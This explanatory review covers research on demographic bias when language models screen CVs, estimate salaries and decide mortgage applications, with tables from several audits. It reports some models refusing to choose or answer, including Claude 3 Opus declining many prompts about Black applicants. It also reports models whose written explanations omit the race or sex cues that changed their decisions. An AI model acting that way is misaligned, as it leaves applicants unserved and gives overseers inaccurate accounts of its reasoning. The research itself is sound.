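Validity is hard to test because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better, and treating human ratings as correct would carry over human errors and biases. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore constructed pairs of candidates for which the right answer was known. They took 186 job descriptions, had language models write a CV that met each job's requirements, and then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so that one candidate in each pair had every relevant qualification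 the other had, and more. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signs of race and sex, for which the right response was to decline to choose.

The results for software engineering jobs show that a model can pass one test and do badly on the other:

| Model | Chose the better candidate, generated CVs | Chose the better candidate, real CVs | Declined to choose between equals, generated CVs |
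|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% |

Llama almost never chose one equally qualified candidate over another, so it would do well in an audit of equal treatment. But it often failed to identify a better candidate. Gemma usually identified the better candidate on the generated CVs, but when candidates were equally qualified, it picked one arbitrarily in most cases.

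About 94% of Llama's errors across the study were refusals to choose, so its low scores do not mean that it usually picked the worse candidate. A refusal could send a case to a person, but that protection disappears if an employer requires a full ranking. Castleman and colleagues also tested forced choices, where an unbiased model should select each group half the time. Models tended to select White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

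Small differences in qualifications were the hardest to judge. When candidates were one qualification apart, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% to 59%. When they were three apart, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 99% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 86% to 97%. Newer and larger models generally did better, and all of the models tested are at least a year old, so current ones may well score higher. The test covers only cases in which one candidate is better on every relevant count. Recruiters more often have to weigh one candidate's longer experience against another's stronger degree, and the test has no correct answers for scoring those choices.

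### Limits of the method

Matched-pair audits measure the effect of a cue, such as a name, but can't separate the effects of the different things it conveys. A model that gives an applicant with a distinctively Black name a lower score could be responding to race, social class or both. Gaebler and colleagues chose the names that most strongly predicted race and sex in a voter register and checked that the models recognised both, but they didn't check what the names implied about class. Auditors could match names on the typical education or income of the people who have them, or repeat the test with other cues, though changing the cue can change the result. In Castleman and colleagues' study, models generally made more arbitrary choices between equal candidates when an award or a professional association stated the group than when only a name implied it.

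An audit can also miss the effects of cues it doesn't change. Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications and found that the differences in pass rates between groups barely changed. The models could still infer race and sex accurately from the remaining text. If an employer removes names from every CV before the model sees it, an audit that swaps names at the start of the process will show no gap, however the model responds to other clues about identity.

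Simulated files are tidier than real ones. On real CVs from an online forum, the share of pairs in which models chose the better candidate fell by an average of nine percentage points, although the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. Using real applications avoids some of this problem, but an auditor still has to edit them to change the applicant's identity, and a missed detail can reveal the original identity.

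One-word answers differ from the scores and written assessments a recruiter might use, and they can hide changes in the probabilities behind them. In Priest's study, Jev's preferred remedy stayed the same across all 36 personas for 63% of the complaints in one set of rewrites. In about a quarter of those complaints, the probability of a payment still varied by more than ten percentage points. Such variation would matter to an employer who ranks candidates by score. The yes-or-no format also produced pass rates that few employers would want. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, too many to help a company with 100 applicants for each post, while GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% under the same instructions.

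Some results depend on the prompt more than others. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four times by translating it into another language and back, and GPT-3.5's ratings still moderately favoured women and minority candidates. The pattern also held when they dropped the request for a written summary, left out the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. However, they ran these checks on only one model, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details about an employer could change the gaps. Gaebler and colleagues also cite earlier audits, with other tasks and applicants, that found disparities in the opposite direction. An employer therefore learns most from an audit that uses the employer's own prompt, pass mark and kind of application, and needs a new audit when any of these changes.

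## Language models in hiring

Recruiters usually find, screen, rank and interview candidates before making a salary offer, and a language model can help at every stage. Many employers manage the process with applicant tracking systems, such as those sold by Workday and Greenhouse, which collect applications, build a profile of each candidate and move people from one stage to the next. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) describe how language models add to these systems, for example by extracting skills and job histories from CVs and matching them to vacancies. Karvonen and Marks list the start-ups Mercor and Paradox, along with LinkedIn and Indeed, among the companies that have brought language models into recruitment.

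*8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers that gives a rough idea of where employers use AI. Resume Genius, which sells software for writing CVs, ran the survey.

| Stage | What a language model can do | Hiring managers whose company uses AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Write the advert, search for possible candidates | 31% for adverts, 32% for finding candidates |
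| CV screening and ranking | Check CVs against the requirements, score them or put them in order | 35% |
| Interview | Hold a first interview, write questions, take notes, summarise answers | 23% for first interviews, 21% for help during interviews |
| Salary offer | Suggest a figure | Not reported |

The survey counts every kind of AI, so the share that involves a language model is unknown. The model's task also differs by hiring stage. Screening may need a yes or no about one person, ranking needs a comparison, and an offer needs a number. A model that treats two names alike in one task may treat them differently in another.

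### How many employers use AI

SHRM, the US professional body for human resources (HR), surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those surveyed, 39% said that their organisation used AI somewhere in HR, and 27% said that it used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers receive more applications, so the share of applicants who encounter AI is probably higher than the share of employers who use it.

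Companies that sell hiring or CV services report much higher figures. The Resume Genius survey in March 2026 put the use of AI in hiring at 79%, and the company's second survey in June put it at 87%, with 58% using AI to screen CVs. O'Bannon (2026), in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, reports a May survey by MyPerfectResume, another seller of CV services. Hirevue, which sells hiring software, reports in its *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily, though only 41% trust it.

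Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. SHRM asked HR staff which areas of their work used AI tools, while Resume Genius asked hiring managers whether their company used AI anywhere in hiring. A manager who drafts a job advert with a chatbot could answer yes to the second question even if the company's HR department has bought no AI tools. The sellers also have a commercial interest in high figures, because applicants who believe that software reads CVs first have a reason to pay for help writing them. SHRM has some commercial interest too, because it sells AI training to HR staff, but its survey is the only one of these that reports low figures as well as high ones.

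### How often software rejects applicants unseen

In the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects some applicants before a person reviews them. Of all the managers surveyed, 26% said it rejects up to a quarter of applicants, 25% said between a quarter and a half, and 14% said more than half.

In the Resume Genius survey two months earlier, only 6% of managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said that it screened out some candidates using rules that people had set. Even if nobody chose both answers, the total is 25%, well short of 65%.

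The two surveys word rejection differently. A manager whose system turns away applicants without a right to work might agree that "AI automatically rejects" people, but not that it does so "with limited human review", because a person wrote the rule. A recruiter who rejects low scorers after a glance could honestly give either answer. Managers may also misjudge their own systems, as some of the employers that the ICO contacted probably had.

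These surveys don't give a reliable figure for unseen rejections, because they count managers rather than applicants and don't separate language models from fixed rules. They do suggest that the practice is common enough to matter and that it produces mistakes employers recognise. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 47% of managers said AI had filtered out candidates they would have advanced, and 51% said they used AI to flag "risky" applicants, such as those with career gaps. Career gaps can be a proxy for disability as well as sex.

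### Callbacks across model generations

Early audits often found gaps against Black applicants or women. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert a CV and a job advert into lists of numbers and measure how close the two are. According to the review by Keita and colleagues, these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Embedding models don't write answers, so the study is weak evidence about models that give a yes-or-no answer about a candidate.

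Gao and colleagues tested that kind of yes-or-no answer. Besides the race comparison, they tested each model on 48,048 pairs that differed in sex. The table shows seven of their 14 models, and "none clear" means chance could explain the difference.

| Model | Released | Race gap and favoured names | Sex gap and favoured names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points, White | 1.92 points, male |
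| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None clear | 5.80 points, female |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points, Black | 1.85 points, female |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points, Black | 0.84 points, female |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 points, Black | 2.12 points, female |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None clear | None clear |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 points, Black | 0.67 points, female |

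No model from 2024 or later clearly favoured White or male names. OpenAI's models went from favouring White and male names to favouring Black and female names, and then to no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then learned to produce neutral models. GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, doesn't fit that account well because it still favours Black names by 1.60 points.

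The evidence for a reversal is also limited, because only one of the models dates from 2023. That model's preferences also vary with the task, since they were reversed on the teaching applications in Gaebler and colleagues' study. It is therefore safer to say that recent models rarely favour White or male names in short yes-or-no tests than to say that all older models did.

Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, which they see as a sign of a common cause in training. In their published figures, the correlation between the race and sex gaps is about 0.3, but it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the newer models, the race gap therefore doesn't predict the sex gap, so an employer has to test for each.

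Testing the same model before and after the later stages of training is a more direct way to examine their effect. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) did this with ten open-weight models from ten developers. They gave each model a vacancy and two short candidate profiles and asked which candidate to call back. One profile stayed the same, while the other appeared with eight combinations of race, sex and age. They covered 76 occupations and reversed the order of the profiles in half of the trials, collecting 121,600 answers from each version of a model.

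Before later training, Gemma 3 called back Black candidates 7.1 points less often than White candidates, and Granite 4 did so 6.5 points less often. Afterwards, Gemma's gap had almost disappeared, and Granite called back Black candidates 1.0 point more often. On average, later training barely changed the race gap in the other eight models. These results support the idea that later training can remove a preference for White candidates, but not that it routinely creates a preference for Black candidates.

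The sex gap changed less on average. The exception was Nemotron Nano 3, which favoured women by 3.3 points before later training and by 9.8 points after it.

### The effect of realistic employer details

An employer's real prompt is likely to contain more than a job title and a profile. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real CVs from information technology to test the effect of adding details about the employer. Every prompt included an instruction to avoid discrimination, in one of four wordings. With a simple prompt that had no employer details, the gaps in four open-weight models were below two points, which matched earlier reports that such instructions work.

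The researchers then added the name of a company, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points.

Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, and gaps for single combinations of model, employer and instruction reached 15. All the clear race gaps favoured Black candidates. The sex gaps were generally smaller and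 favoured women.

A 12-point gap is about four times the largest race gap that Gao and colleagues measured. Their prompts also named the employer and its location, so those details alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The culture description, the selection rule, the longer CVs and the anti-bias instruction could each contribute. The simple prompts also included the instruction, so it could matter only in combination with something else. A strict pass mark might also put more candidates close to the cutoff, where a small effect from a name is enough to change the answer, but this is speculation.

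An employer could not have predicted these results from the simple test or from the models' explanations, none of which mentioned race or sex. Activation editing, which changes a model's internal state while it runs, reduced the gaps in the open-weight models.

Most of the prompts still lacked a detailed job description, which made them simpler than a real employer's. The models are also at least a year old, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for current ones, though the lesson about testing with realistic prompts doesn't depend on them.

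### Choosing between two candidates

Comparing candidates directly can reveal preferences that individual scores hide. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. It presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%, and all 22 models favoured women.

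Rozado then changed the cues one at a time:

- Adding a line that stated the candidate's sex raised the women's share to 58.9%.
- Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and giving each label equally often to the men's and women's CVs, removed the gap.
- Adding pronouns after one candidate's name raised that candidate's chance of selection to 53.0%, for men as well as women.

When the models rated the same CVs one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women was negligible. This is probably because two similar CVs can both get an 8, but when a model has to pick one, even a very weak preference can decide the choice. The 13.8-point gap in the forced-choice test therefore can't be compared directly with the gaps in yes-or-no tests. It is most relevant to the end of a recruitment round, when the remaining candidates are often close in quality.

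The models' preference for women was also stronger in professions that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48. They favoured women in every profession, although the small difference for carpenters could be due to chance. This suggests that the models combine a general preference for women with stereotypes about who does which job.

The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, 27 percentage points more often than the candidate listed second. Order can also favor some groups over others. If a system lists candidates alphabetically, for example, groups whose surnames tend to start with early letters gain an advantage that would not show up as identity bias in a name-swapping test.

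Newer models have the same weakness. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of its 150 hiring scenarios described two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The prompt stated the groups outright and told the model to pick one candidate.

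All six models favoured the candidate listed first. When the results were averaged over both orders, all six also leaned towards the marginalised candidate in hiring. Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference by group was only −0.11, on a scale from 1 (always choosing the privileged candidate) to −1 (always choosing the marginalised one). Its preference for the first position was 0.80 on a similar scale. An audit that always listed the privileged candidate first would have made the model appear to discriminate against marginalised groups.

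Bhargava and colleagues also compared two ways of asking about candidates. One pair of candidates for a technician's job differed only in race. When asked whom an employer would pick, Claude Opus 4.6 said probably the White candidate, and cited documented discrimination. When asked who should get the interview, it picked the other candidate. A recruiter who asks which applicant is "likely to be hired" may therefore get a forecast that reflects other employers' prejudice and mistake it for a judgement of merit.

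Two other recent audits found that names had little effect. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, using names that suggested race or ethnicity as well as Indian surnames associated with particular castes. They found little or no bias. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did, and comparisons depended on the order of the CVs.

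The second audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) by Vohra and Ravikiran, covered hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, which prevents them from searching for striking results later. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a clear effect after correction for multiple testing, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Whether the model rated or ranked the candidates made about as much difference as the candidates' identity.

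These null results make it unlikely that every language model has a large name bias in every hiring task. They don't refute the gaps that other researchers found, because those studies used different models and prompts. GPT-5.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models are the newest commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic in any of these audits. Both companies have since released newer models, which none of these studies tested.

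### Salary estimates

Women do better than men in most of these callback tests, but Keita and colleagues found that models gave higher salary estimates for men. They tested five models in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert, and the male versions of the CVs got higher average estimates in all ten combinations. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. The estimates for men remained higher under 48 different ways of analysing the data. Telling the models to go by the name alone widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations and more than doubled it for Mistral as an ordinary recruiter, from $2,088 to $4,846.

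The salary results conflict with the callback results partly because the studies were designed differently. Gao and colleagues changed only names, while the CVs in the salary study also differed in titles, pronouns and descriptions. When the salary researchers gave the same person both sets of descriptions, the men's wording raised the salary estimate by $824 to $2,245 in every model and role tested. An employer might regard a phrase like "technical lead" as a real qualification, so this part of the difference isn't purely an effect of sex.

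The age of the models also matters. One of the five, GPT-3.5, favoured men in the callback test as well. Four of the five models have a close counterpart in that test, and comparing these pairs shows how much of the conflict remains. The salary figures below are for the ordinary recruiter role, and the versions of DeepSeek and Llama may differ slightly between the two studies.

| Model | Callbacks, only names changed | Salary, all cues changed | Salary, only name, title and pronouns changed |
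|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.92 points, men | $1,130, men | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.85 points, women | $899, men | None clear |
| DeepSeek | 2.12 points, women | $1,924, men | $1,208, men |
| Llama | 0.84 points, women | $2,082, men | $1,171, men |

GPT-3.5 favours men for both callbacks and salary, so its results don't conflict. GPT-4o-mini no longer estimates higher salaries for men when both versions of the CV use the same descriptions. The conflict remains for DeepSeek and Llama, which favour women for a callback but estimate a higher salary for a man with the same record.

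For these two models, the type of output is the most plausible remaining explanation. A salary estimate can reflect men's higher average pay even if later training has taught the model not to reject women. When both versions used the same descriptions, DeepSeek no longer clearly favored men in the senior HR role, but Llama still did.

Other outputs showed weaker patterns. Job recommendations for the male versions leaned slightly towards management. Differences between racial groups varied by model. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, GPT-3.5 gave clearly different salaries in 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, while Llama gave clearly different salaries in none.

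An employer who tested only the screening stage could therefore conclude that a tool slightly favours women, then underpay them by following its salary estimates. A difference of 1% to 3% is small in one offer, but later percentage rises would preserve it. However, the estimates did not involve a vacancy, a budget or an employer, and nobody has shown how far they would influence a real offer.

### Age and disability

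Most of the research focuses on race and sex, but human employers also discriminate on other grounds. Keita and colleagues cite a review of nearly all the field experiments on hiring discrimination published between 2005 and 2020, which found that discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity.

Bone and colleagues provide the best evidence on age, which they signalled through graduation year. After later training, all ten models favoured younger candidates, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. Later training lowered the callback rate of older candidates by 3.6 points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. Published versions of Olmo 3 from several stages of its training suggest that the shift comes from the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage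 also brought the largest improvement in Olmo 3's ability to match qualifications to jobs.

So later training may reduce one kind of bias and increase another. Developers may have paid less attention to age than to race and sex, but the study didn't test that. Graduation year is also an imperfect signal of age. The older candidates had the same work history as the younger ones, so their earlier graduation year could also suggest slow progress or missing years. A human recruiter might read it the same way, and real older applicants would usually have more experience to list.

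Bone and colleagues also measured how often different models reject the same person. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half of the time. This happened to 5.6% of candidates before the models' later training and 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what employers want. But 20.1% of the older candidates were excluded, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. Each candidate faced the same rival for the same vacancy every time, so these figures probably overstate how often this would happen to someone who applied for ten different jobs.

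There is less evidence on disability, and it is older. Keita and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues in which adding disability-related awards to a CV lowered its ranking by GPT-4. A customised version of the model with instructions about inclusion was less biased. The drop is worrying because an award would normally help a candidate, but GPT-4 is several generations old. The study also tested only one cue on one model, so it can't show how current systems respond to an employment gap for medical treatment or a request for an adjustment at interview.

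### The five comparison questions for hiring

1. How many decisions do the models touch? Probably a large number, because use is highest among big employers and screening applies to every applicant. About a quarter of employers in SHRM's survey used AI in recruiting, but no survey counts the applicants that a language model assessed.

2. How large is the gap, and which group does it favour? In short yes-or-no tests, models from 2024 onwards show race gaps of 0 to 3 points, in favour of Black names where they are clear. Sex gaps mostly favour women and are usually below 3 points. Realistic employer details have produced gaps of up to 12 points in the same directions. Salary estimates favour men by 1% to 3%, and the clearest age gaps favour younger candidates. Human employers in the largest field experiment favoured White names by 2.1 points, so the models' race gaps are often no larger but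 tend to favour the other group. The noise floor is mostly unknown, and the order of candidates can outweigh their names.

3. How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? One lost interview is usually a modest harm, unless many employers use models that agree with one another, which is the danger for older applicants in particular. A low starting salary can last for years.

4. How likely is anyone to notice? Applicants can rarely tell, and 20% of the hiring managers in Resume Genius's June survey said that their company didn't disclose its use of AI to candidates. Employers may not notice either. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said that their organisation had no formal measure of whether its AI investments succeeded, and the models' explanations don't mention race or sex even when these change the decision.

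5. How can the person get the decision corrected? An applicant can ask the employer to look again, but a recruiter who follows the model's advice may simply confirm the result, and the job may already have gone to someone else. Legal action is slow, although applicants in the US case *Mobley v. Workday* are pursuing the software's supplier and not just individual employers.

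## Language models in lending

A lender has to verify the applicant's identity, check the income, savings and debts on the application, estimate the chance that the borrower will fall behind on payments, and price the loan. Conventional software has estimated that risk for decades. Lenders have mostly used language models for the reading and writing that accompany the estimate, work that used to fill much of a loan officer's day.

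Most of the research concerns US mortgages. Many of these loans end up with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders and set rules for the loans they accept. According to WTOP's May 2026 overview, *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem*, both have used automated underwriting systems for more than 30 years. The early systems checked whether an application met certain criteria. In January 2026 Fannie Mae added machine learning models to its system to assess risk better, but such software can work from figures alone, without a language model.

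| Step | What conventional software does | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Collects answers on a form | Guides the borrower in a chat |
| Documents | Stores the files | Reads bank statements and tax returns, spots missing papers |
| Guidelines | Tests figures against fixed limits | Answers a loan officer's questions about the rules and the file |
| Risk and approval | Calculates a score, approves or refers the case | Suggests a decision, or passes the case to a scoring system and explains the result |
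| Credit memo | Fills in a template | Drafts the written case for or against the loan |

*TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the bank uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks by itself, to gather missing documents and verify data. Univest, a bank in the eastern United States, uses AI to summarise complicated tax returns and leaves the decision to a person. Rocket Mortgage said in 2025 that it was building a chat service that uses several language models to guide borrowers. *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI also does routine work on existing mortgages. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

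A language model can affect a lending decision without making it. If it leaves a second income out of its summary of a tax return, the underwriting software will work correctly but calculate the risk from an income that is too low.

### How many lenders use them

Generative AI, the kind that produces text, was rare in credit decisions until recently. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 44 institutions, mostly banks with more than $100 billion in assets, in the second half of 2024 for *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*. None had fully deployed generative AI to gather information for commercial credit decisions, though 27% were piloting it. Only 12% of the North American respondents had deployed it for any purpose in their credit business.

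For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026. About 26% had fully deployed AI for credit risk and underwriting and 28% were still piloting or developing it, for a total of 54%. AI for customer support was more common, at 74%. For at least one purpose, 71% of the firms used generative AI and 52% used agents.

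The 54% can't be compared directly with McKinsey's figures because it includes conventional machine learning. In addition, more than half of the firms were fintechs, which adopt AI faster than established banks, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey therefore doesn't show how many lenders use a language model in credit decisions.

Lenders can now buy such a product, which is the clearest change since 2024. In March 2026 the online lender Better launched an app that connects ChatGPT to Tinman, its underwriting system. HousingWire reports that loan officers can add their own guidelines and prices, submit a borrower's data and documents, and underwrite the loan to the rules of more than 45 investors. Better advertises approvals in as little as 47 seconds in its press release, *Better Announces First Conversational Credit Decision Engine in ChatGPT with OpenAI*.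 WTOP reports that Better's median decision time is two minutes and 24 seconds.

ChatGPT appears to be the interface, while Tinman applies the investors' rules. If so, a more conventional system may still decide whether to approve the loan. Identity cues would then pose a risk mainly by affecting how the language model reads the documents and explains the result to the loan officer.

### How human lenders and rule-based systems compare

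Loan approval rates differ widely by race even without language models. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites federal figures for conventional home purchase loans in 2023, when lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. These figures don't adjust for differences in applicants' finances.

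Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data to make that adjustment. Minority applicants tended to have much lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they had. These and other observable risk factors explained most of the racial difference in denial rates. The researchers also found signs of risk factors missing from their data, so some of the remaining difference may not be discrimination either.

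The government-backed automated systems, which don't use race as an input, also approved minority applicants less often than White applicants. This may amount to disparate impact, depending on whether the risk factors justify the gap.

Other researchers put more weight on the remaining difference. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found that minority borrowers had less access to credit than otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer, but that differences in the cost of credit were close to zero. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller differences in access but slightly larger ones in cost. A language model that replaced a loan officer's judgement could therefore reduce discrimination or add to it, and should be compared with how lenders decide now.

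### The same mortgage application with a different race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024, last revised August 2025) report the most detailed experiment on this question in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and White) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). In each prompt, they listed the loan's main facts, stated the applicant's race, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

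To estimate the effect of race, they fitted this equation to the 6,000 answers:

answer = a × credit score + b × Black + a fixed amount for each loan

The fixed amount accounts for everything the six versions of a loan share, such as income and property value, so b measures the difference between the Black and White versions of the same loan. The approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants, and the interest rate was 0.35 percentage points higher.

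Dividing the effect of race by the effect of credit score converts it into credit-score points. A score 61 points higher raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the effect of race, about 8.5 percentage points, was as large as that of a drop of about 120 points in credit score (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). For interest rates, the same calculation gives about 30 points. The 120-point figure is so high partly because GPT-4 Turbo's approvals responded only weakly to credit scores.

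Bowen and colleagues then varied how they signaled race and the instructions they gave. The figures are averages over all three credit scores, except in the second row.

| Test on GPT-4 Turbo | Approval gap in favour of the White version | Extra interest on the Black version |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Race stated, credit score of 654 | 13.3 points | 0.47 points |
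| Race implied by name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| Race implied by city | None clear | 0.06 points |
| Race stated, told to "use no bias" | None clear | 0.14 points |
| Race stated, told to comply with lending laws | About 2.5 points | About 0.25 points |

The gaps were larger for riskier loans, whether the risk came from a low credit score, high debts or a small deposit. On an average loan of $334,000, an extra 0.47 percentage points of interest costs a borrower about $100 a month, or $35,700 over 30 years. Applicants described as Hispanic also did worse than White applicants, but the gap was smaller than for Black applicants. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 1.6 percentage points lower for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds, and it charged them 0.17 percentage points more interest. It showed no clear difference between men and women.

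Names and cities are more realistic signals of race than a stated race, but their effects were much smaller. Bowen and colleagues compared the cities with the highest and lowest share of Black residents in each state. In twelve states the shares differed by less than five percentage points, so the city was often a weak signal of race. A name or city can also suggest income or local house prices, although the prompt already gave the applicant's income and the property's value.

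The anti-bias instruction, "You should use no bias in making this decision," was placed before each question. It removed the approval gap at every credit score but left two-fifths of the gap in interest rates. It also lowered the rates offered to White applicants by 0.11 points, so it did more than reduce racial differences. Bowen and colleagues tested it on only one model, and only with race stated outright. It may work less well when a name or an address implies race, because the model has no explicit label to disregard.

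Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were also tested with race stated. All eight models offered Black applicants higher interest rates. Approvals were less consistent, with no clear gap for GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3, while the smaller Llama 3 approved everyone. On average across the models, the approval gap was equivalent to about 52 credit-score points, and the interest-rate gap to somewhat more than 20.

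Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants but nearly all of those about White applicants, often refusing on the grounds that race should play no part in the decision. When it did answer, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants. A lender using it would have had to process more of the Black applicants' files by other means, which could cause delay.

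All eight models were available in April 2024 and are now several generations old, so the results are only weak evidence about the size of any gap in current models. The results still provide good evidence that training on the text of anti-discrimination laws did not stop a model from using race.

### Whether higher risk explains the gap

A model might charge Black borrowers more because they are more likely to miss payments. Bowen and colleagues tested this explanation on a separate set of 1,000 mortgages issued in 2022, with true credit scores and repayment records up to 2024.

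| Who set the rate | Extra interest for Black borrowers | After adjusting for credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.15 points | 0.03 points, not clear |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race withheld | 0.30 points | 0.06 points, not clear |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race disclosed | 0.68 points | 0.43 points |

Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points. The real lenders, who priced these loans without GPT-4 Turbo, showed no clear racial difference in pricing after accounting for risk. GPT-4 Turbo added a large difference only when it was given the borrower's race.

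Withholding race brought the model's pricing close to the human baseline. The sample contains only approved loans, so it can't show whether the same is true of denials. The prompts also contained no name or street address.

### Newer tests with names and neighbourhoods

More recent tests with names have found little bias in loan decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open-weight models mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names, and found no bias in the models' decisions. The models still represented race internally, and researchers have begun to test fixes to such internal representations on loan files. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which included lending, also found no clear effect of identity. Manhattan Institute (2026) reports that most models slightly favoured women in decisions such as promotions, university admissions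 and loan approvals.

Agarwal and colleagues got very different results by changing the neighbourhood. They took 8,373 applications from 2023 that real lenders had denied, all for homes in areas with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. For each one, they made a second version that kept the applicant's finances the same but replaced the area's data with that of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region. Average incomes in the two areas, relative to the region, were within 10% of each other.

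Three of the four models denied the original version more often. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic areas in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the versions set in White areas. Anti-bias instructions had mixed effects on the average gap:

| Model | Gap in denials, no instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
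|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 5.6 points | 14.1 points |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 8.2 points | 9.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 4.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | Near zero | 1.8 points |

All of these gaps favour the White areas. A general instruction to obey credit discrimination law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points, although similar legal wording helped with GPT-4 Turbo.

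The models also had to choose from nine standard reasons for each denial. When Mistral denied both an application from a Hispanic area in New York and the same application set in a White area, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White-area versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute that reason. Llama-Open-Finance cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. Instructions against bias made the difference in "other" more common across the four models. An audit that counted only approvals would have missed these differences in the reasons given.

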